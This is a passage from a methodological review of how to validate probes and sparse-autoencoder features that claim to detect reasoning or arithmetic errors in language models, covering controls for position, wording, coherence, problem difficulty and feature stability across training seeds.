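The origin control shows that the probes could detect position to some extent. The within-position control shows that position helped little in predicting the original labels, since knowing the success rate at each position raised the AUROC only to about 0.55. The probes for both models scored well above that and beat the within-position control on every task. This is good evidence that Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes do more than track position.

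The labels record the result of an intervention rather than errors, but both controls would work unchanged for an error probe. Neither would rule out the possibility that the probe detects difficult questions rather than errors. Shuffling labels across questions also breaks the link between each question and its label, so a probe that only recognises hard questions would beat the within-position control too.

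Position can correlate with correctness even among answers to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the correct answer stated its final result later than the incorrect one in 78% of 237 pairs. A rule that always picks the answer with the later result would therefore be right 78% of the time. To rule out position, a researcher needs pairs in which both answers state their results at about the same point.

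### Why sparse features may follow wording

The checks so far compare predictors on existing text. Ma and Liang instead changed the text to test whether supposed reasoning features depend on the wording. They also gave a theoretical reason to expect that the features would.

Their theorem describes a simplified activation with two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", that always points in the same direction. The other represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, and it spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The SAE has an ideal direction for each component. With sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the best code takes $\lambda/2$ off the size of every component and sets any smaller component to zero. The cue is one large component, so it loses little, but the varied part consists of many small ones, and most of them vanish. If $b$ is the overall size of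 the varied part, the expected share of its energy (its squared length) that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, if both parts have size 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the cue keeps 81% of its energy. The varied part keeps at most 48% when spread over 100 directions, 5% over 400, and 0.3% over 900. Ma and Liang prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest values.

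The theorem assumes that reasoning has no direction of its own, so it can't show that a feature for reasoning is impossible. Ma and Liang present it only as motivation for their experiments. The assumption may well be false for errors, since Goel and colleagues' linear probes detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98. If a model represents false results along one direction, falsity has the same role as the cue in the theorem, and the SAE should keep it.

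### Token injection

Ma and Liang selected 100 candidate features at a time by comparing reasoning traces with ordinary web text, and found the tokens on which each feature fired most strongly. They then inserted a few of these tokens into web text that contained no reasoning. They had eight ways of doing this, such as placing three tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting a three-token phrase. The texts were 64 tokens long, so three tokens made up about 5% of each. They compared 500 texts with insertions against 500 without, and classified each feature by its strongest response to any of the eight methods:

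| Class | Cohen's d | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | At least 0.8 | p < 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | p < 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | p < 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | |

In the main experiments on three models, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the first three classes. With three more models and other ways of ranking features, the range was 43% to 96%. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) later reran the procedure on one configuration and closely reproduced the original class counts, getting 46, 12, 21 and 21 against 46, 12, 19 and 23.

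The headline range, however, includes weak effects. A d of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56, so the inserted tokens barely change the feature's activation. If only large effects are counted, the range in the main experiments is 23% to 66%, and for the smaller Gemma-2-2B only one or two features in 100 showed a large effect. In the configuration that responded least in the main experiments, inserting tokens produced 94% of the average rise in activation that reasoning text produced, but only 36% of the rise in the median. For many of these features, the tokens explain part of the response and context may explain the rest.

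The comparison texts had nothing inserted, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the text rather than from these particular tokens. A control for position is also desirable, because placing the tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of features in one configuration. Inserting the same number of unrelated tokens in the same places would control for both the disturbance and the position.

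Ma and Liang also steered one model with three of its top features. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. These drops are large, though Ma and Liang describe the changes in accuracy as minimal or negative. Two of the scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably disrupted the model's answers in general. This result doesn't help determine what the features detect.

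### Paraphrases and counterexamples

Features that don't respond to a few tokens might still respond to a style. Ma and Liang therefore gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examples of the text on which each remaining feature fired and asked it to guess the pattern. The model then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- Text without reasoning that should activate the feature. It counted if the activation was above half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning examples.
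- Paraphrases of reasoning that should leave the feature inactive. They counted if the activation was below one twentieth of that maximum.

Each round produced five candidates of each kind. The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three valid counterexamples of each kind. Gemini 3 Pro then used the evidence to classify the feature. None of the 248 features in the main experiments or the 126 in the additional experiments qualified as a reasoning feature.

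One feature, for instance, fired on maths solutions in the style of "First, I need to" and on instructions for inflating car tyres in the same style. It did not fire on an impersonal paraphrase of a division problem. This is strong evidence that the feature responds to first-person planning language.

Other counterexamples are less convincing. One describes someone working out which tyre looks low, which is arguably reasoning. One paraphrase turned an account of planning how to discuss the ethics of AI into a plain statement about risks in data collection, which removed most of the reasoning along with the style. The same language model generated the texts and classified them as containing reasoning or not, so the classifications were not independent.

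### Whether any feature could pass

When every feature fails a test, the test may be too strict. Even a very good feature could easily fail this one. Suppose a feature is wrong on only one in ten of the hardest texts Gemini can write. Ten rounds would include 50 attempts of each kind, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of at least three failures of each kind, which is enough to fail the test, would be about 79%.

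The features in the study did much worse than that. Ma and Liang give the number of rounds for 153 of them, and 75% of these produced enough counterexamples within two rounds. The hypothetical feature with a 10% failure rate would do so only about 0.5% of the time. The strict stopping rule therefore does not explain most of the failures.

A positive control would have answered the objection more directly. Researchers take a feature already known to track its construct and confirm that it passes the same procedure. Ma and Liang report no such control, so their procedure might reject any feature. A suitable control is hard to specify for reasoning but easy for arithmetic errors. A short program can output 1 on the digits of a false result and 0 everywhere else, and the researcher can submit these values as if they came from a feature. Any counterexample that the language model finds to this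 program must be wrong. A second program that outputs 1 after the word "wait" should fail, and if it passes, the test is too lenient.

The percentages themselves don't transfer to error features. Ma and Liang picked their candidates by comparing web text with reasoning traces on maths and general questions. The two also differ in style, so style features were likely to rank highly. Features chosen by comparing true and false versions of the same equation don't have this bias. Ma and Liang's results also concern single SAE features, and they acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. A probe that uses the whole activation could still find it.

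The method transfers to errors, and it works better for them because a calculator can check whether a test text, even a paraphrased one, contains an error. For a feature labelled "arithmetic error", the researcher would insert words such as "wait" and "mistake" into correct working, with neutral words in the same places as a control. The feature should not respond to either. The researcher would also restate false equations in other words, such as "adding 471 to 327 gives 788", and the feature's activation should stay high.

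### Coherence with the earlier text

A correct step usually fits what came before it, so a detector can appear to detect correctness when it is really detecting coherence. Kim, In and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *DECODE*, tested this in *PAIR* on tasks in which a model calls software tools over several turns. They put an error in one earlier turn and left the turn they were scoring unchanged. Probes trained on clean histories became much less accurate when the history contained an error.

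Kim and colleagues then tested the probes on turns where coherence and correctness conflicted. Some turns were fluent but wrong, and others were right but contradicted an earlier mistake. All three probes on activations scored at or below chance, so they tended to rate the fluent wrong turns at least as highly as the correct ones. A probe on attention statistics, which summarise how much the model draws on earlier tokens, stayed well above chance.

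According to the paper's main text, both kinds of turn in this test set followed a history with an error, but according to the appendix, the wrong turns followed clean histories and only the repairs followed corrupted ones. If the appendix is right, a probe could fail by giving low scores after any corrupted history, even if it does not measure coherence.

Task length is also a possible confound in this study. On one of the benchmarks, the accuracy of the activation probes fell from 0.85–0.90 when the error was in the previous turn to 0.60–0.68 when it was at least seven turns back. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model settles into its mistaken account over time. But no task had more than eight turns, so only the longest tasks could have an error that far back, and longer tasks may be harder to score for other reasons.

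A cleaner test is possible with arithmetic, using a question about 327 + 471 and two short lines:

| First line | Second line | Fits the first line? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 327 + 471 = 798 | The total is 798 | Yes | Yes |
| 327 + 471 = 798 | The total is 788 | No | No |
| 327 + 471 = 788 | The total is 788 | Yes | No |
| 327 + 471 = 788 | The total is 798 | No | Yes |

The researcher measures the feature's activation on the number in the second line. Both wrong totals are 788, so the set also needs the same four rows for 317 + 471, where 788 is right and 798 is wrong. An error feature should fire whenever the second line is wrong, whether or not the first line is correct. If the feature instead fires whenever the two lines disagree, it is detecting contradiction, like the number-matching components that Bertolazzi and colleagues found. A monitor built on it would miss a mistake that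 the model repeats and raise a false alarm when the model corrects one.

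## Ruling out problem difficulty

A detector can pass the checks on length, position and wording and still respond only to how hard the problem is. Models make more errors on hard problems in almost any dataset, and they represent difficulty before they begin to answer. A probe trained to separate right attempts from wrong ones is therefore likely to pick up difficulty.

### What the activations contain before the answer

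Several studies have trained probes on activations from the end of the question, before the model has attempted an answer and so before there is any error to detect. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), such probes predicted difficulty ratings with a correlation of up to 0.88 for problems from an American school mathematics competition and 0.81 for programming contests. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a linear probe could sort unseen olympiad-style problems by difficulty level and gave lower difficulty scores to the school word problems in GSM8K.

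People and models don't find the same problems hard. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, linear probes on one set of competition problems predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. Errors depend on how hard a problem is for the model, so adjusting for human ratings only partly controls for difficulty.

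Question-only probes also predict whether the model will answer correctly. In the table, the text predictor is a classifier on embeddings of the question for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, and a TF-IDF classifier for *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. (Success means a correct single answer, except for GPT-OSS, where it means a correct majority vote of five, and for programming, where one correct program in five is enough.)

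| Study and test questions | AUROC of question-only probe | AUROC of text predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, trivia, six models | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| The same probes, trained on trivia, on simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| The same probes, trained on trivia, on GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |
| *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.64 |
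| Mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B with low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The simple arithmetic row is a concern for any probe said to detect arithmetic errors. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a direction using only trivia questions, and it predicted, before the model answered, whether the model would get questions like "What is 5 plus 2?" right, with an AUROC of around 0.8. The same direction was close to useless on GSM8K. They conclude that the signal doesn't transfer to mathematical reasoning, but given the result on simple arithmetic, the obstacle is probably the multi-step word problems rather than the arithmetic. Probes trained on mathematics do better, as the later rows show.

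Activations don't always predict correctness better than the text does. On trivia, the embedding classifier, which used embeddings from a different company's model, did better than the probe for five of the six models. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, question length alone predicted whether Qwen2.5-1.5B's single answers were correct better than the linear probe did (0.73 against 0.68).

Question-only probes show how high an AUROC can get without access to the reasoning. They are also useful for choosing which of several models gets each problem. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used them this way and matched the strongest model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark at about 70% lower cost.

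### Splitting the AUROC

Some of the pairs that an AUROC compares, each with one correct and one incorrect attempt, come from the same problem, and the rest come from different problems. If $\lambda$ is the share from the same problem, then averaging each group separately and weighting by its share gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

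With $c_i$ correct and $w_i$ incorrect attempts at problem $i$, the share is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_i c_i w_i}{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)\left(\sum_i w_i\right)}$$

Bulut uses this decomposition to show the limits of pooled results. A score that depends only on the question is the same for every attempt at a problem, so all its same-problem pairs are ties and its within-problem AUROC is 0.5. If the dataset has one attempt per problem, as many do, there are no same-problem pairs, so $\lambda$ is zero and the pooled AUROC is based entirely on comparisons between problems.

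Suppose a model passes 50 easy problems 90% of the time and 50 hard ones 10% of the time, and we collect one attempt at each. We expect 45 right and 5 wrong on the easy problems, and 5 right and 45 wrong on the hard ones. A score that knows only easy from hard ranks the 2,500 pairs like this:

| | 5 wrong attempts at easy problems | 45 wrong attempts at hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 45 right attempts at easy problems | 225 ties | 2,025 ranked correctly |
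| 5 right attempts at hard problems | 25 ranked the wrong way | 225 ties |

The AUROC is (2,025 + 450/2) / 2,500 = 0.90, without a glance at any attempt.

More attempts don't help much if the researcher still pools them. With ten attempts per problem, and either nine or one of them right, each problem supplies 9 same-problem pairs. These make up 900 of the 250,000 pairs, so $\lambda$ is 0.0036. A detector that ranked all 900 correctly and guessed on the rest would have a pooled AUROC of 0.502. This detector would be perfect for choosing the best of ten attempts at a problem, but its pooled AUROC would be far below that of the score that only separates easy problems from hard ones.

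Pooling results from a test set of mixed difficulty can produce an effect related to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data differs from the pattern inside each group. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) makes this connection. It warns that pooling can even reverse the ranking of two methods, and reports averages over the separate parts of its data instead.

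### A signal after four tokens

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had Qwen3-8B attempt 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems once each, always choosing the most likely next token. A linear probe on the activations of the first four reasoning tokens predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the final answer would be right. David concluded that models internally assess their chances of success after only a few tokens.

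David did check some rival explanations:

- Within the easy problems the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77, and within the hard ones 0.72.
- The uncertainty of the next token and the length of the text so far, used together, reached at most 0.59.
- Among long traces only, the early AUROC stayed above 0.84, so the result doesn't depend on short traces dropping out.

Only the comparison within easy and within hard problems controls for difficulty, and it does so only partly. Each bucket combines two of the benchmark's five levels, problems within a level also differ in difficulty, and the levels are human judgements. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a score based only on the bucket would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe's AUROC is about 0.07 higher, and that gain could come from finer differences in difficulty or from the attempt itself.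 The data has only one attempt per problem, so no analysis of it can compare attempts at the same problem.

Another doubt is that many of the answers labeled wrong may be unfinished. David stopped every attempt at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. According to the study, 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that limit, and about 620 answers were wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports this problem on GSM8K, where 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, but 94.2% of the answers that could be parsed were correct with a limit of 448. If David's limit had the same effect, the probe was partly predicting which problems need long solutions.

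### Bulut's tests

Bulut scored difficulty for each attempt as the share of other attempts at the same problem that were right, without using the question or the trace. Across 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems, this score reached an AUROC of 0.873 (interval 0.870 to 0.876). For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt had succeeded. On 64 science questions that Llama-3.3-70B had attempted 256 times each, the same method reached 0.917.

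The method's scoring slightly lowers its own performance. When one of two attempts is right and the other wrong, the wrong one gets the higher score because the other attempt succeeded. Given this result, the published range of 0.79 to 0.95, which includes the hidden-error-awareness probe on the first reasoning step, is no evidence against the probes following difficulty, though the result doesn't prove that any of them do.

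To find out what one such probe had learned, Bulut rebuilt David's on public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems:

| | David | Bulut |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Attempts per problem | 1 | 256 |
| Token limit | 512 | About 32,000 |
| Pooled AUROC after 4 tokens | 0.84 | 0.849 (0.735 to 0.919) |
| Pooled AUROC later on | About 0.8 until around token 100 | About 0.55 from token 32 |
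| Within-problem AUROC after 4 tokens | Cannot be calculated | 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) |

The within-problem figure comes from the 22 problems with a reasonable mix of right and wrong attempts (5,632 in total). It stayed close to 0.5 at all ten points Bulut tested, up to token 512.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper, and I would trust it for Bulut's rebuilt probe, but less so for David's. The two pooled results agree after four tokens, but by token 16 Bulut's was no longer distinguishable from chance, while David's stayed high. The models, token limits and ways of choosing tokens all differed, and any of these could explain the gap. Bulut's explanation is that the model's early activations reflect the prompt and that this effect fades, which fits the results from the rebuilt probe but not David's.

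Bulut also ran a new experiment, after writing down the analysis plan. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted MATH problems. The question-only baseline used the official difficulty level, the topic, five counts from the problem's text and the name of the model. Bulut then added fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens of each attempt, such as how uncertain the model was and how much its activations changed from one token to the next. Adding these summaries raised the AUROC on held-out problems from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with an interval from −0.054 to +0.167.

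This null result is weak because the test set had only 33 attempts at 17 problems, and the interval includes gains large enough to matter. Removing the official difficulty level from the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91, which suggests how noisy these estimates are. Fifteen summaries could also miss something that a probe on the full activations would find. Bulut acknowledges most of these limits, describes the result as a failure to detect a gain rather than proof that there is none, and puts more weight on the within-problem comparison.

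### What was left within problems

A probe trained on pooled attempts might miss within-problem information because difficulty is much easier to learn. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average activation from its attempts and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 (0.522 to 0.588) after 32, and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

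Bulut then trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. After only four tokens, the probes for three problems separated right from wrong attempts well, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. In two of the three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so the model apparently failed after little or no reasoning. The third is the most interesting case because its failed and successful attempts were similar in length, but it is also the least secure. When Bulut shuffled the labels, the highest AUROC among the 22 problems sometimes reached 0.76 by chance, and the probe trained on the other problems ranked this problem's attempts backwards (AUROC 0.33).

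The three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, and Bulut's headline average weights each problem by its number of failures. A detector could work very well on these three problems and barely change the average. This is a good reason to report the result for every problem as well as the average.

*Operational Proto-Introspection* has the best evidence against difficulty as the explanation. Its probe read the first 48 tokens of answers to logic questions, before the model had stated a conclusion. In 73 held-out pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%). Scoring with token probabilities and facts about the question did so 52% of the time. Difficulty can't explain the probe's result, since both answers in a pair are to the same question.

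The probe was right on 76% of pairs in which the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, and on 52% of the rest. It may therefore be detecting how quickly an attempt reaches its conclusion. On GSM8K it was right on 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with guessing. So information available early in an attempt can reflect more than the difficulty of the problem, but it is not obviously information about errors.

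Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found a similar division in a different signal, the model's certainty about each next token. They tested five models with four measures of certainty. In all twenty combinations, certainty was better at separating questions the model tends to get right from questions it tends to get wrong than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, certainty performed close to chance at separating answers to the same question. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, and the weaker information about correctness appeared mostly near the end.

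Zhou and colleagues then used early certainty to decide how many answers to generate for each question, and late certainty to weight the votes among them. This method used 82.4% fewer tokens than always generating 256 answers and taking a simple majority, and it raised accuracy slightly, from 78.71% to 79.54%.

### How far the null result reaches

Bulut's experiments used small models, and larger ones might carry more information about their own attempts. The within-problem test covered only mathematics. The rebuilt probe also used activations from a version of the model compressed to 4-bit precision, whereas the original model had generated the attempts at full precision. The compressed version chose the same token as the original about 91% of the time, and the mismatch could hide a faint signal.

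The more important limit is that all the tests stop early. A model that has written four tokens has not yet made a mistake in its working, so a probe can only predict whether it will. The null result counts against the claim that models represent from the start which attempts will fail. It provides very little evidence about a feature that fires on the wrong answer after the model has written 327 + 471 = 788. It also doesn't count against the error-detection direction for DeepSeek R1, because the paired design there already holds difficulty fixed.

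Probes that predict whether an answer reached partway through a model's reasoning is correct fall between these two cases. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut long traces into chunks that each ended in an answer, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to mark the answers, and trained a small classifier on the activation at the end of each chunk. (This is not the team that compared automatic and human labels for steps.) The probes generally had AUROCs above 0.7, and the one for a 32-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.9 on the AIME competition. The study had no question-only baseline or within-problem score.

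Bulut predicts that those two controls would shrink the reported gaps substantially. As of September 2026 the prediction was untested. The existing results point both ways:

- Within a chunk, the probe's accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points between the 10% mark and the end, where it peaked at 79%. The problem doesn't get easier or harder along the way, so the probe probably picks up something besides difficulty. It could be the correctness of the answer, or only its form.
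- Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop the model once an answer looked right, which saved about 24% of the tokens at nearly the same accuracy. They compared this with stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers. A rule that stopped early on easy problems and late on hard ones would also beat a fixed number, and it would need no information about the attempt.

The prediction should be easy to test, because a single trace often contains several answers, some right and some wrong. A researcher could compare answers within each trace, but would then need to control for the position of each answer.

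Subhnil and colleagues tested a probe at the end of the trace on two Qwen3 models. Its AUROC was 0.81, against 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used eleven simple features of the trace's text. They had decided in advance that only a lead of 0.05 would count as use of the activations, and the probe fell short of that on both models. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction. I read this as a small but real contribution from the activations, but the result is pooled across problems, so it leaves open whether the probe can predict errors within a single problem.

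### Comparing attempts at the same problem

The best way to control for difficulty is to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. This requires sampling several attempts at each problem, with some randomness so that they differ, and only problems with both outcomes are useful. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, four attempts will include both outcomes only 34% of the time, ten attempts 65%, and 32 attempts 97%. It therefore takes less compute to run a few attempts at many problems, pick those with middling pass rates, and collect fresh attempts at these for the test.

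The researcher keeps the test problems out of any training data, calculates an AUROC for each problem, and averages the results. Bulut weights problems by their number of failures for the main figure, the decomposition above requires weighting by the number of pairs, and Zhou and colleagues weight all questions equally. Any of these weightings is defensible if the researcher chooses it before seeing the results. The confidence interval should come from resampling whole problems, because attempts at the same problem are not independent.

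Small samples leave it largely unclear whether problem difficulty explains a result. The 73 pairs in *Operational Proto-Introspection* came from 43 questions and gave an interval almost 20 points wide, while Bulut's 22 problems, with 256 attempts each, gave an interval about 6 points wide.

Holding the problem fixed does not control for length, position or wording, as the hasty answers and the very short failures both show. A detector that passes the within-problem test should therefore be compared with those baselines again, this time on the same-problem pairs.

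The test also leaves out problems that the model always fails. In the hard mathematics problems that Subhnil and colleagues used, more than half of the wrong traces came from problems the model could hardly ever solve from scratch. For such problems, if the detector scores individual steps, researchers can compare its score on the wrong step with its scores on correct steps in the same trace, matched as closely as possible for position. They can also correct the error by hand and compare the two versions, though the edit may change other things too.

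### Adding the feature to a question-only baseline

When each problem has only one attempt, as can happen in logs of real use, the researcher can measure how much the feature improves on a predictor that sees only the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* calls this kind of baseline the control that probing studies most often omit. The calculation is the same as for length and wording.

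A gain over the baseline is weaker evidence than a good within-problem score, because the feature may only be measuring difficulty better than the baseline does. Suppose the baseline contains only the official difficulty level, and the feature tracks how hard the problem is for the model. The feature will then improve the prediction even if it contains no information about errors. The baseline therefore has to be as strong as possible, and should include the question's text, topic and level, as well as the output of a probe trained on the activations at the end of the question. Bulut acknowledges that such a probe would have been a stronger control than the text-based one in the new experiment.

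A pass rate from other attempts at the same problem is better still, but those attempts should not be in the test. Suppose six of ten attempts are right, and each attempt's pass rate is calculated from the other nine. A right attempt then gets 5/9 and a wrong one gets 6/9. Combined with another good estimate of difficulty, that small difference can reveal whether the attempt was right.

How the predictors are combined also matters. An early analysis in *Operational Proto-Introspection* compressed 24,576 activation values together with a few simple features. The simple features kept only about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" probe was effectively a probe on the activations alone.

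Li, Ma and Wang (2026) avoid this problem in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They reduce each source of information, such as the prompt, the answer's text or the token probabilities, to a single score, and then combine the scores. The activations add only one more score, so they can't swamp the others. They also check that the combined baseline is not appreciably worse than its best component, because a badly built baseline makes any addition look good.

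The experiments used factual questions about computer security, not reasoning problems, but the results show why the baseline matters. On multiple-choice questions, adding Llama's activations to the baseline raised the AUROC for predicting errors by 0.060. When the baseline also included the full text of the model's response, the gain was 0.039. On a task where the model had to produce catalogue numbers for known weaknesses, the gain was only 0.004, even though the activations predicted errors well on their own.

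### Looking only at correct attempts

Another check is to plot the feature's value against the problem's pass rate, using only correct attempts. An error feature should stay low at every pass rate, while a difficulty feature will rise as the pass rate falls. For an arithmetic-error feature, the same plot would use true sums that vary in difficulty for the model, perhaps because some involve carries.

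Zheng and colleagues found that correct answers to hard problems contain more flawed steps than correct answers to easy ones, so even a good error feature may activate more on correct answers as problems get harder. Single equations give the cleanest test, because a calculator can confirm that they are true. If a feature activates more on harder true equations, it is responding at least partly to difficulty, even if it also responds to errors. A fixed threshold would then flag some true equations because they are hard and miss some false ones because they are easy.

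## Checking reliability and agreement across methods

Every check so far depends on correlations or AUROCs, and noise lowers both. If a feature's scores shift when something irrelevant changes, a weak correlation with errors may only mean that the feature measures errors unreliably. A weak correlation with difficulty is just as ambiguous, because noise can hide a strong link. Researchers therefore need to know how reliable their measures are before comparing them.

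Running the same text through the same model twice gives the same score, so a useful reliability check has to vary something that shouldn't affect it, such as the SAE's random seed, the probe's training examples, or the wording of the test equations.

### Retraining the autoencoder

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and paired up their features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no partner in any of the others.

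Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing in another run. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs of three sizes. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, averaged the cosine similarities of matched feature pairs.

| Source | SAE | Agreement between seeds |
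|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | 30% of features shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 33,000 features | 42% shared |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512, 4,096 and 32,768 features | 92%, 87% and 55% matched |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | 75% average chance of reappearing |
| Song and colleagues | SAEs with a fixed number of active features | Average cosine of 0.80 |

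The last row is an average, not a share of features, so 0.80 could mean that every feature has a fairly close partner, or that most have a near-perfect one and the rest have none. In the GPT-2 experiment, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5% of them. Features in large SAEs are less stable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that often fewer than half reappear when the seed changes. It recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss.

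An error feature is probably more likely than most to be unstable, because mistakes are rare in ordinary text and the unstable features in GPT-2 fired less often than the stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44%). A feature can also be unstable when its label scores well. One of Paulo and Belrose's features had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" (slightly shortened here), which scored 0.865 on detection. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on fragments of longer words.

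Stability checks can reveal problems that automated scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although some descriptions still scored well. But as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a feature's recurrence across runs doesn't validate its meaning. A feature for three-digit numbers after an equals sign could appear in every run and be mislabeled "arithmetic error" each time.

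A model may still hold the information a feature represented even if the feature disappears when the SAE is retrained. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same low-dimensional region of activation space, but each SAE divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in synthetic data by placing 20 of 100 known features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. If an arithmetic-error feature disappears on retraining, the researcher should check whether a combination of the new SAE's features detects the same errors.

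Agreement across SAE training seeds matters more for some claims than for others. If a company flags answers with one fixed SAE, differences between seeds do not affect its false alarms. But a researcher who claims that the model has a feature for false sums needs that feature, or at least its region, to reappear when the SAE is retrained with a different seed.

The type of SAE also affects stability, though the studies disagree about how. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of features were unstable in SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, like the one in the formula near the start. However, these SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with the penalty were more stable, while Song and colleagues found the opposite in the settings they chose. Differences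 in how many features never fire may explain part of the disagreement. Longer training improves stability, but about 8% of features in the GPT-2 setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

### Agreement that comes from the setup

Two runs can agree because they started out similar. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined a type of SAE with a reputation for stability and found that every run had started from the same decoder directions, so the distance between runs was zero before training. With random starts, this type converged more slowly than an ordinary SAE, ending with a distance between runs of about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary SAE.

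*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between two runs with different seeds, and over 99.5% of features found their best match at their own position in the list. SAE features have no natural order, so independent initial weights would have scrambled the positions. The runs almost certainly shared their initial weights, in which case the 0.93 mostly measures robustness to the order of the training data. Similarly, Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection used the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs is weak evidence that their features would reappear under a new seed.

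Cosine similarity can also overstate agreement. Activations often have a large average component, and directions that share it will have a high cosine similarity even if they otherwise differ. Brzozowski and Chung measured an average cosine of 0.36 between cluster centres in one language model's activations, but only 0.002 after subtracting the mean. Anyone reporting stability should say what differed between the runs and whether the activations were centred.

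### Refitting a probe

A probe's weights can vary greatly depending on which examples it is trained on. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes on different subsets of the same data and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between their weights. It concluded that the probes had learned substantially different decision boundaries.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the cosine alone. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine of the weights is −0.8, so the probes seem to be nearly opposites. But the second coordinate hardly varies, so both scores depend almost entirely on the first, and they correlate at 0.998. A cosine that takes the covariance of the activations $\Sigma$ into account shows this:

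$$\cos_\Sigma(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}$$

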